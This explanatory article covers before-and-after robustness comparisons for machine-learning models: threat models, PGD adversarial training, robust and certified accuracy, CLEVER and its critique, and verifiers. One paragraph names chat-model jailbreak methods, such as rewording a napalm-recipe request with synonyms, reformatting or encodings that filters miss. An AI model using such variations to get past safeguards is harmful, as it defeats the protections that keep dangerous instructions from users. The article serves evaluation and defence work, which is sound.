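# Before-and-after robustness comparison: measuring whether a change to a model makes it harder to break

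## What a before-and-after robustness comparison is

A before-and-after robustness comparison tests whether a change to a machine-learning model has made it harder to break. A developer measures how well the original model resists attacks, changes it, and then measures the modified model on the same evaluation data. The change is often extra training, but it can also be an input filter or new safety instructions. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, and developers of language models now use it to check whether their safeguards have any effect.

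Robustness here means resistance to someone who is searching for failures. Testing on randomly drawn inputs measures this poorly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches deliberately may find the failure directly, so the test has to include an attack.

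### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an IBM article by Nicolae and Sinn (2018), shows a photograph of a giant panda that a neural network classifies as a capuchin monkey after noise is added. A person sees no difference between the original and altered pictures.

Researchers need to express "no visible difference" as a number before they can test against it. A digital image stores the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A pixel budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of those numbers by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this budget in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* on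 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, which gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to change. Each change has little effect alone, but the attacker can choose all of them to push the model towards the same mistake. Researchers write the budget as ε and call it an ℓ∞ limit, meaning that it caps the largest change to any one value.

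The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In the image case, a full threat model might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows the network's parameters, and may change each pixel value by up to 8. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a statement, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Mądry and colleagues give an example that shows why it can be trivially false: an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can then tell what the original picture showed.

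The same three entries apply to language models, but their contents differ. Suppose a developer has trained a chat model to refuse requests for a napalm recipe. An attacker rewrites the request until the model answers it. A prompt that succeeds in this way is a jailbreak. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists several ways to vary such a prompt, including synonyms, changed formatting and text in an encoding that a filter may not recognise. The attacker's goal is a reply that contains the recipe. The attacker typically sees only the model's replies and can type anything, up to a set number of tries.

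This case has no counterpart to the pixel budget. The rewritten prompt can look nothing like the original, as long as it still asks for the recipe. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detection, where an attacker may rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. A second difference is that a photograph comes with a correct label, whereas a person, rule or model, called the judge, has to decide from the chat model's reply whether the attack succeeded.

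### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The change that researchers have studied most in this setting is adversarial training: they attack the model during training and train it on the attacked inputs, with the correct answers attached. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

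Here *x* is an image drawn from the data 𝒟, *y* is its correct label, δ is an alteration, and 𝒮 is the set of alterations the threat model allows, such as all those within 8/255. The loss *L* is a number that is large when the model's answer is badly wrong, and θ stands for the model's parameters.

The inner step of the formula, the maximum, keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. This search is an attack, and Mądry and colleagues carry it out with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget and computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 during training. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the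 parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Training alternates between the two steps, so the attacks are always computed against the network's current parameters.

A low final loss would guarantee that no allowed alteration could do much harm if the inner search always found the worst one. But PGD can miss it, because the loss has many separate peaks and PGD climbs whichever one is near. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the peaks had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find much worse alterations, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Adversarial training therefore gives a reason to expect a more robust model, but researchers still have to measure whether it produced one.

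### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. The comparison includes it because many changes lower it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and their consequences mild. For a chat model, the nearest equivalent is its behaviour on harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test but be useless, so OWASP asks testers to run benign inputs as well.

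Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still gets right when the tester attacks each of them. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. HEART's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of robustness tests, uses a separate term, adversarial accuracy, for a score that counts only the inputs the model got right before the attack. The two scores can differ a good deal for the same model. In 2017, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack, a figure that applies only to that attack and that budget.

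Attack success rate is the usual score for language models, and lower is better. It is the share of attacks that succeed, where an "attack" can mean either a single attempt or a goal that testers may attempt several times. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and 30 of the requests succeed exactly once, the rate is 3% counted by attempts (30 out of 1,000) but 30% counted by goals (30 out of 100). A developer who counted by goals before a change and by attempts after it would report a tenfold improvement even if the change had no effect.

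A before-and-after robustness comparison scores a model before and after a change to it. Each version has a clean score and a score under attack, which makes four numbers. In HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, "before" and "after" instead refer to an attack on one model, and the gap between the two scores indicates how much that attack hurts the model.

### The comparison as a procedure

An early statement of this use comes from a conference talk by an IBM researcher in London. Chen (2018), in *How CLEVER is your neural network?*, described a "before-after scenario" in which a user scores a model's robustness before and after applying a defence, and reads the improvement off the scores. The score he had in mind was CLEVER, an estimate, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, of how small an alteration must be for no attack to succeed. The procedure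 works with other scores too:

1. Fix the evaluation data, the threat model, the attack and the score.
2. Score the original model.
3. Make the change.
4. Score the modified model in the same way.
5. Report the difference, with the clean accuracy of both models beside it.

In symbols, if *s* is the score under the conditions fixed at the start, the result is

$$\Delta = s(\text{modified model}) - s(\text{original model})$$

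A positive Δ is good news for robust accuracy and bad news for attack success rate.

Two of these steps need more care than they seem to. The evaluation data should be items that neither model trained on. The adversarial training demonstration in HEART's *How to Create Defenses* trains and tests on the same twelve images, which is fine for a tutorial, but the results can't be used as evidence. The phrase "in the same way" is also ambiguous, because a tester can either reuse attacked inputs made against the original model or run the attack afresh against each model.

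Mądry and colleagues report results for ordinary and adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, their network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, and 6.4% under a one-step gradient attack. With adversarial training, a network of the same design scored 98.8% and 95.6%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by 89.2 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. That gain applies only to the one-step attack. Under a harder attack, 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 starting points, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 89.3%.

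Current guidance applies the procedure to language models. In its guide to red teaming (structured attempts to make a system misbehave), Microsoft recommends testing versions of a product with and without mitigations to assess how well they work. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body for AI developers, likewise has teams apply mitigations and then re-run their evaluations. In OWASP's slightly different version, testers add mitigations and repeat the test until the system passes. This shows whether the system is now acceptable, but not necessarily how much each mitigation contributed.

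### Three claims that a difference may have to support

This section and later ones use an invented example. A tester uses 1,000 test items and one attack to score a classifier before and after adversarial training.

| | Right on clean items | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 900 (90.0%) | 450 (45.0%) |
| Modified model | 840 (84.0%) | 480 (48.0%) |
| Difference | −60 (−6.0 points) | +30 (+3.0 points) |

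The developer now wants to announce that adversarial training made the model more robust. That announcement contains three claims, and the table provides a different amount of evidence about each.

**The modified model scored higher on this test.** It scored 480, and the original model scored 450. This result covers only these 1,000 items, this attack and this run, and the difference could be due to luck.

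The claim that the modified model is harder to break under this threat model covers every alteration the threat model allows, including those nobody tried. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works, and an attack that fails may just be a poor attack. Each score under attack is therefore an upper bound. At most 450 of the items are safe with the original model and at most 480 with the modified one, which doesn't establish that more items are safe with the modified model. If a better attack cut the modified model's score to 400 and left the original's at 450, the ranking would reverse, even though the first test counted correctly.

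When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those attacks and had no robustness against PGD. A comparison that used only the one-step attack would have missed the problem. For the same reason, the Alan Turing Institute's guide *Adversarial Training Evaluation* calls for testing with attacks that weren't used in training. For language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because some compare unlike quantities and others rely on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to.

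**The change caused the gain.** A modified model may be harder to break because of something else that changed between the two tests. Suppose the developer in the example also moved to a wider network while adding adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that extra capacity alone, with no attacked inputs in training, made networks more resistant to one-step attacks, so some of the 30 additional items could come from the width. The developer can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the width by comparing only these two models. Carlini and colleagues recommend ablation studies, in which the tester removes parts of a defence and scores what remains.

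## Scores for robustness and how they respond to a change

In the invented example, robust accuracy rose by 30 items at one budget. Another score, computed from the same two models, might show a larger gain or even a loss. The common scores for image classifiers all measure the minimum distortion, but they summarise it differently, and some overestimate robustness while others underestimate it.

### Minimum distortion and its bounds

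The minimum distortion of an image is the size of the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. Researchers may measure this size as ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, or as ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Many small changes can add up to a large ℓ2 size.

Nobody can check every possible alteration for a large network, so testers usually bound the minimum distortion instead of computing it. In the notation of Weng and colleagues,

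$$\beta_L \;\le\; \Delta_{\min} \;\le\; \beta_U$$

Any successful attack gives an upper bound, β_U, on the minimum distortion. If an attack changes the model's answer by changing pixel values by at most 12 levels out of 255, the minimum distortion is at most 12, and a better attack may lower the bound to 9. A lower bound, β_L, requires a proof that no alteration up to that size changes the answer. Attack-based scores can therefore overestimate robustness but never underestimate it, and proof-based scores do the reverse.

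For very small networks, a program can find the exact value. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, 2017) used Reluplex, a verification program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. By running it repeatedly, they narrowed the minimum distortion to within 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. They compared two versions of an MNIST network with 24 units in each layer, one with ordinary training and one with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. For each of ten digits, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches per network.

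Reluplex finished 35 of these searches on both networks. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 levels to about 42. No future attack can overturn this 4.2-fold gain, but it covers only those cases, on a network much smaller than practical image classifiers.

The experiment also measured how much an attack can overestimate the minimum distortion needed to fool a model. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses gradients to search for the smallest successful alteration. On the same 35 cases, it found average distortions of 0.042 before adversarial training and 0.18 after, a 4.3-fold gain. The attack missed the true minimum by about 12% on one network and 11% on the other, so the errors nearly cancelled in the comparison, but such errors don't always cancel. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum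 was between 21% and 47% below what the attack found. If an attack does that badly on the modified model and well on the original, the comparison will show a gain even if the change had no effect.

### One budget, an average and a curve

In terms of minimum distortion, robust accuracy at a budget ε is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \text{the model is right on } x_i \text{ and } \Delta_{\min}(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\}$$

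Plotting A(ε) for every budget gives a robustness curve, which starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is one point on this curve. The average minimum distortion is the area under the entire curve, if misclassified images count as having zero distortion. If the tester uses an attack to estimate the distortions, the curve and both scores can be too high.

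The point and the area can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has four images, with these minimum distortions in pixel levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | Robust accuracy at a budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 75% |
| Modified model | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 25% |

The average rises by half because image 1, which was already safe at a budget of 8, becomes much safer. The average doesn't show that two other images stop being safe at that budget.

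Median distortion and accuracy at a fixed perturbation size can rank real models in opposite orders. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reported both scores for eight CIFAR-10 models, measuring accuracy at 8/255. Two of the models were RSE, which averages its predictions over random noise, and Convex, which was trained for provable robustness. Against an iterative attack closely related to PGD, RSE had the larger median distortion (0.018 versus 0.016) but the lower accuracy (23.5% versus 34.3%). A developer who replaced either model with the other could therefore report an improvement by choosing the score that favored the new one.

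Even with the same score, which model looks better can depend on the budget. Dong and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Both models were trained for a budget of about 8/255. At that budget, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% against the iterative attack. It still led at 0.05 (about 13/255) but was behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish the curves instead of a single point.

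A single point on the curve is still enough if the threat model fixes the budget before the test. If the attacker can change pixels by at most 8 levels, it doesn't matter that the curves cross at 30. But a developer who sees the curves first could then announce the budget at which the change did best.

Drawing a curve takes more work than measuring a point, but how much more depends on the attack. An attack such as CW returns a distortion for each image, so the tester can draw the whole curve from one run by counting how many distortions exceed each budget. PGD works at a fixed budget, so the tester has to search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack iterations or queries at a fixed budget. This second curve distinguishes a model that an attack breaks completely in 10 iterations from one that takes 100,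 even though both end at zero accuracy.

The first curve can also show that an attack has failed. Once the budget reaches half the pixel range, an attack can turn every picture into the same grey square. The model can give that square only one label, so with ten equally common classes, its accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 10%. If the measured accuracy at that budget is still 40%, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist.

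### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no alteration within a given radius changes the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls this certified robust accuracy. Certified accuracy can't overstate the robust accuracy at that radius, because it leaves out every input for which the proof failed.

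A lower bound on one model and an upper bound on the other can settle a comparison. In the invented example, at most 450 items were safe with the original model. Suppose the developer now proves that 460 items are safe with the modified model, under the same threat model. Then more of these items are safe than before, whatever attack anyone invents later. If the proof covers only 380 items, the modified model's true count lies somewhere between 380 and 480, and the question stays open. In general, a gain on the test items is proven when

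$$\text{certified accuracy (modified)} \;>\; \text{accuracy under attack (original)}$$

Certified accuracy can rise after a change to a network even if no additional image has become safe. A proof can fail because an adversarial example exists or because the proof method is too crude for that particular network, and some changes make a network easier to analyse. Carlini, Katz and colleagues saw this with Reluplex, which finished 81 of its 90 searches on the adversarially trained network within the time limit, but only 38 on the original. They therefore computed the 4.2-fold gain only from cases that finished on both networks.

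Curves of certified accuracy can also cross. On CIFAR-10, the larger of two networks that Hu and colleagues trained without extra data had a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a radius of 72/255, compared with 56.4% for an earlier design called AOL. At a radius of 108/255, AOL was more accurate, with 49.0% compared with 43.3%.

These radii are measured in ℓ2, so they limit the attacker much more than the ℓ∞ budgets above, even when the number is larger. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a level each. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8 levels each. A certified accuracy at 36/255 in ℓ2 therefore isn't directly comparable to a robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

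### How CLEVER estimates a lower bound

CLEVER, the score that Chen proposed for before-and-after comparisons, estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion for networks too large to verify exactly. The bound comes from a theorem, and CLEVER estimates the one quantity in it that nobody can compute.

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and answers with the highest. Call the winning class *c* and some other class *j*. The margin between them is

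$$g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$$

An attacker who wants the answer *j* has to push this margin down to zero. How large an alteration that takes depends on how steeply the margin can fall. The Lipschitz constant L_j is the greatest amount by which the margin can change per unit of distance, so for any alteration δ of the image x₀,

$$g_j(x_0 + \delta) \;\ge\; g_j(x_0) - L_j\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The argument so far proves that the right-hand side stays at or above zero when the size of δ is at most the margin divided by L_j. For example, if the margin is 3 and can fall by at most 10 per unit of distance, changing the input by less than 0.3 cannot produce the answer *j*.

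The difficulty is L_j. It equals the largest gradient norm of the margin, meaning its steepest slope, anywhere in the region around the image. Weng and colleagues used a ball of radius 5. An exhaustive search of the ball is out of the question when a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions and an ImageNet photograph, in their tests, has 150,528. They estimate L_j from a sample instead:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the gradient norm of the margin at each. For ℓ2 distortions this is the ordinary length of the gradient; for ℓ∞ distortions it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
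2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L_j.

The last step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. As samples grow, the distribution of their suitably rescaled maximum can approach only one of three families, if it settles down at all. The reverse Weibull is the family with a finite upper limit:

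$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{k}\right\}\ \text{for } y<a, \qquad G(y)=1\ \text{for } y\ge a$$

The parameter *a* is the upper limit, *b* the spread and *k* the shape. The largest norm in the sample will usually fall short of the true maximum, and the fitted *a* extrapolates beyond it. With that estimate written as L̂_j and the radius of the ball as *R*, the untargeted score, which covers an attacker who will accept any wrong label, is

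$$\text{CLEVER}(x_0) = \min\left\{\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{\hat L_j},\ R\ \right\}$$

If the sampling misses a steep region, L̂_j is too small and the score is too high. Weng and colleagues used a standard statistical test to check how well their curve fit the sampled gradients, and found no significant mismatch for at least 93% of images on every network. This supports their choice of curve for those gradients, but it can't rule out a narrow steep region that no sample reached.

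### CLEVER and the CW attack before and after two defences

Weng and colleagues then scored networks with and without two defences. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network gave to each class, instead of the plain labels. Bounded ReLU caps the output of the network's internal units. The table gives average ℓ2 values for untargeted attacks on 100 test images, leaving out any the network misclassified.

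| | CLEVER | Distortion found by CW |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, original network | 0.072 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR, defensive distillation | 0.130 | 0.285 |
| CIFAR, bounded ReLU | 0.045 | 0.159 |
| MNIST, original network | 0.721 | 1.500 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.865 | 1.548 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 0.833 | 1.337 |

On CIFAR, defensive distillation raised the CLEVER score by 81% and the CW distortion by 46%. The attacks still succeeded on every image tested, because CW has no fixed limit on distortion and enlarges the alteration until it works. A success rate of 100% before and after would have hidden the change, while the distortions show that the attacker now has to alter the image more. The alteration needed is still small. The distilled network's ℓ2 distortion of 0.285, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each value by about 1.3 levels out of 255, compared with 0.9 for the original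 network.

The MNIST results for bounded ReLU are harder to interpret. CLEVER rose from 0.721 to 0.833, which suggests a more robust network, but the CW distortion fell from 1.500 to 1.337, which suggests a less robust one. The distortion found by a second attack also fell. If CLEVER's estimates are right, the average minimum distortion lies between 0.721 and 1.500 for the original network and between 0.833 and 1.337 for the modified one. These ranges overlap, so the change could have made the network more or less robust. Weng and colleagues nevertheless read the higher CLEVER score as evidence that the defence had made the network more resilient.

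The rise in the untargeted CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833 is weak evidence that the bounded-ReLU network is more robust, because CLEVER evidently overestimated its robustness in targeted tests, where the attacker needs one particular wrong label. For randomly chosen labels, the network's average CLEVER score was 2.565, while the CW attack needed a distortion of only 1.923. A true lower bound on the minimum distortion can't be larger than a distortion that has already worked. The same thing happened with the other two choices of target label, but not with the original MNIST network. The bounded-ReLU network also had the worst statistical fit of the eleven networks, and its score depended more on the number of samples than the others' did.

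The problem also occurred in Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Its CLEVER score exceeded the distortion CW needed on up to 25% of images, though usually by a small amount. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was at most 4%.

### Goodfellow's staircase and the authors' reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a general recipe for making the score fail. Take an ordinary, undefended network and put a staircase function in front of it, which rounds every pixel value up to the next step:

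$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x \rceil}{c}$$

With *c* = 255 steps, the network receives almost the same image as before, so it is about as easy to fool. But a staircase is flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point almost never lands on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, the estimate of L_j is zero, and the network gets the highest possible CLEVER score. This is gradient masking, which also makes gradient-based attacks fail.

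The theorem only covers functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks because it has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The function then meets the theorem's condition, but shortening the ramps can make the chance of sampling any of them as small as one likes. He added that computers store numbers to limited precision, so a gradient can unintentionally round to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He cautioned against treating an estimate of a bound as an actual bound.

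Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers who know what is inside their own network. A designer who has added a staircase, which rounds the input image, can work around it with backward pass differentiable approximation. The program applies the rounding when it computes the network's output but ignores it when it computes the gradient, which works because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They also pointed out that gradients often vanish in the final step, which turns logits into probabilities, and that they compute CLEVER from the logits, before that step.

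To test the workaround, they scored a 121-layer ImageNet network on 100 images, with and without two input transformations. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, which is a coarse staircase, and the other applied JPEG compression. For the runner-up class, usually the easiest wrong answer to produce, the CLEVER score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with the staircase and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither transformation raised the score, which is the right result if neither makes the network harder to fool.

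*CLEVER*, huanzhang12's code page, also rejects Goodfellow's argument about limited precision. It says that software for training networks calculates gradients from each layer's formula, not by nudging the input and checking whether the rounded output changes.

The reply deals with the staircase when the designer knows about it, and it is right that limited precision doesn't by itself turn every network into a staircase. But a gradient that software computes from a formula can still round to zero inside a saturated unit, and reading the logits avoids this only at the network's last step. More importantly, someone has to notice the problem and apply the workaround by hand. If the modified model hides its gradients in a way that its developer didn't plan, CLEVER can rise for the same reason that an attack fails. Goodfellow's point about bounds therefore stands. *Towards Fast Computation of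 Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) later accepted it, comparing CLEVER with proven bounds and stating that CLEVER is not a certified bound.

CLEVER is still useful as a cross-check. A score above the distortion that an attack needed is certainly too high, and a score far below it may mean that a stronger attack exists. A developer comparing two models also has to use the same version of CLEVER for both. *On Extensions of CLEVER* introduces a second-order score that accounts for how fast the gradient changes. On one CIFAR network with random target labels, the second-order score averaged 0.036, about a quarter lower than the first-order average of 0.049.

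### Certified networks and verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent certified methods divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant, as CLEVER does, but replace the estimate of that constant with a proven upper limit. If two consecutive layers can each stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of 2, together they can stretch it by at most a factor of 4. Multiplying across all the layers gives a valid limit, but usually a very loose one. Ten such layers give a limit of 1,024. If the network never stretches any difference by more than a factor of 20, the certified radius is about fifty times too small.

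Researchers therefore design networks in which the product stays small. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work and note that such a network produces a certificate with a single forward pass, the computation needed to classify the image once. LipNeXt, designed by Hu and colleagues, uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so the limit for the whole network is 1.

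On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network classified 85.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. These guarantees hold against every attack within the radius, but they lower clean accuracy. They also require a network built for the purpose, so a developer can't get a useful certificate of this kind for an ordinary original model.

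Randomized smoothing is the main alternative for ℓ2 alterations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). It classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It applies only to the combined classifier, so a developer who reports the guarantee has to deploy that classifier.

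Verification programs, the successors of Reluplex, can work on networks that nobody designed for certification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the annual contest between them. A typical task gives the program a network, an image, a budget and a time limit. The program can prove that no alteration within the budget changes the answer, produce one that does, or run out of time. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, because a false proof is worse than no proof. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose to decide the result.

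A verifier gives three counts for both the original and the modified model: items proven safe, items with a known adversarial example, and items left undecided. A developer should report all three. If the first count rises after the change but the second stays the same, the additional proofs came from undecided items, and the modified model may be easier to verify without being more robust.

The number of items matters too. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes a verifier run on an MNIST network before and after adversarial training. For one image of a 3, the original network had adversarial examples that it classified as a 5 or an 8, and the adversarially trained network had none within the same distance. The experiment used one image for each of three digits and checked only the network's fully connected layers. The verifier's proofs cover only those three images, which are far too few to support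 the paper's conclusion that adversarial training enhances robustness.

All these certificates depend on a numerical distance between the original input and the altered one. Rewritten prompts have no such distance, so testers of chat models generally rely on the attack success rate, which gives no guarantee about attacks they didn't try.

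## Why accuracy alone misleads, and how to allow for it

Any robustness score is hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy when it isn't under attack. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust. Accuracy under attack also counts mistakes the model makes without any attack, so it can change even when robustness doesn't.

### Clean accuracy and robustness in 18 ImageNet models

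Between 2012 and 2017, the clean accuracy of the best networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from about 57% to 83%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested 18 ImageNet networks from seven families of designs to see whether that progress had made them easier to fool.

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random and, for each network, excluded the ones it misclassified. They searched for the smallest alteration that would make the network give a particular wrong label. They used an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD for ℓ∞ distortions and the CW attack for ℓ2 distortions. Both attacks succeeded nearly every time on every network, so the researchers compared the sizes of the distortions instead of the success rates.

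Among the networks to which they fitted a curve, the distortion fell in step with the logarithm of the error rate. For the iterative attack with a random target label, the fit was

$$\ell_\infty\ \text{distortion} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$$

where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. For AlexNet, the oldest of the networks at 56.9% accuracy, this gives 0.038, or about 10 levels out of 255. For NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, it gives 0.011, or about 3 levels.

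Su and colleagues concluded that better accuracy generally reduces robustness. Their logarithmic curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier. No other network in the study beat any of these six on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two networks on the frontier, the more accurate one must therefore be less robust, so choosing these six guaranteed that the curve would slope downward, although its logarithmic shape is still a finding.

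The networks off the frontier don't show this trade-off. One of the MobileNets, a family designed for phones, had 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, yet it was among the easiest to fool while AlexNet was the hardest. Within three of the families, fooling deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ distortions. In one of those families, the ResNets, clean accuracy also rose with depth, from 75.6% to 77.8%. The more accurate of two networks may therefore be more or less robust than the other.

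Dropping misclassified photographs also meant that each network was tested on a slightly different set. To check whether this mattered, Su and colleagues repeated the attacks on the 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly, and found the same trend.

### What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

The evidence that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy is much stronger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of each of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with a published figure for ordinary training of the same or a similar design. The table gives the averages. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

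| | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The 186 comparisons are uncontrolled. The ordinary and adversarial networks often came from different groups with different training recipes, and about half of the matches use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. On CIFAR-100 only ten matches are exact, and for those the average drop in accuracy is 14.0 points instead of 17.5. But only two of the adversarial networks were more accurate than their match, each by about 0.4 points, and it would be odd for differences in recipe to favour ordinary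 training almost every time.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting the conflict is unavoidable. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an item's label is +1 or −1, and it can look at two kinds of evidence:

- One strong feature, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time.
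- 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01. The average then has the right sign 97.7% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can move the average from 0.02 on the correct side of zero to 0.02 on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 90% accurate, because a shift of 0.04 can't turn +1 into −1. Switching to that classifier raises robust accuracy from 2.3% to 90% and lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to 90%.

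Real images may contain many features that are useful for classification but easy to manipulate. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) lists this among the standard explanations for the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Dong and colleagues tested, comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its loss has one term that rewards correct answers on clean images and another that pushes the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, away from the data. Putting more weight on the second term favors robustness over clean accuracy. *FrameShield* (2025), which presents a system for detecting unusual events in video, reports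 that replacing standard adversarial training with TRADES slightly raised clean performance and lowered performance under PGD on every dataset.

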